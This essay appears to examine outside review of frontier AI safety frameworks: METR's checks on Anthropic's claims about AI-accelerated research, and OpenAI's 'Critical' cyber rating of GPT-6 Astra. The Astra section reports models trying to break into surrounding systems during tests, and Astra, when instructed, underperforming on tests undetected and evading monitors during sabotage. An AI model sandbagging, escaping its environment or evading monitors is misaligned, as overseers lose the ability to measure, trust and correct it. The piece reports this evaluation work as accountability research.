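Readers of the public report couldn't have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to two. Anthropic told them that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

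METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

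This was a real check, because METR found a problem with Anthropic's account that the public couldn't have found, and published it. METR had also disagreed with the company before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, so other researchers can see where the gaps are, but they can't repeat the analysis. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR has less reason to make the company look good, but it needs Anthropic's permission for access.

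METR has also worked with less access and less control over what it published. For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and had ten business days with the model. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another section of the August report, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it removed nothing. A reader who knows only that METR "reviewed" something can't tell which of these arrangements applied.

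METR's November review also covers a different danger from those that concern a hospital using a Mythos model. It found the risk from automated research low, but that finding doesn't show whether an attacker could get hold of the model or whether the model's agents would stay within the hospital's own network.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's framework sets danger levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls strong enough for the Critical level.

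OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the cyber capabilities of Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days later, with its most advanced cyber capabilities restricted. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also block some legitimate defensive work.

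The rating itself is well supported. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the test of exploit building on which Kimi K3 had scored 32 percent. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. On December 1, three months after Astra's release, Britain's AI Security Institute said its Zero Energy results also supported the rating.

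It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI put off writing the safeguards standard for the Critical level, expecting to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its large training run on August 28, after putting new requirements in place. Someone who reads "halt further development" literally would probably object to the smaller-scale work. OpenAI could reply that it had already strengthened its controls, and no outside body has the authority to settle the question.

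OpenAI's tests of Astra's behavior are encouraging. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard ExploitGym tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.

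OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. When researchers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without anyone noticing, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. Astra seems to misbehave less often, but its misbehavior would be harder for OpenAI to catch. A perfect result on the ExploitGym test would be more reassuring if monitoring had also improved.

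OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, since it makes its own product look less safe. But outsiders played only a limited part in the decision to release Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment tests by the British institute and by Apollo Research, and the institute also tested how well monitoring worked. Under the framework, however, OpenAI decides when a model needs outside testing. An internal group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them.

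That discretion matters more as governments increasingly rely on such documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new laws increasingly treat companies' frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold the companies accountable. It is much easier for a regulator to check whether OpenAI published a safeguards report than to check whether its standard for "sufficiently" protected is the one the public would want.

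OpenAI's framework sets no danger level for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company instead deals with political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations. If a health ministry used an OpenAI model to argue people out of false beliefs about vaccines, outsiders would find no threshold in the framework for deciding when the model had become too persuasive.
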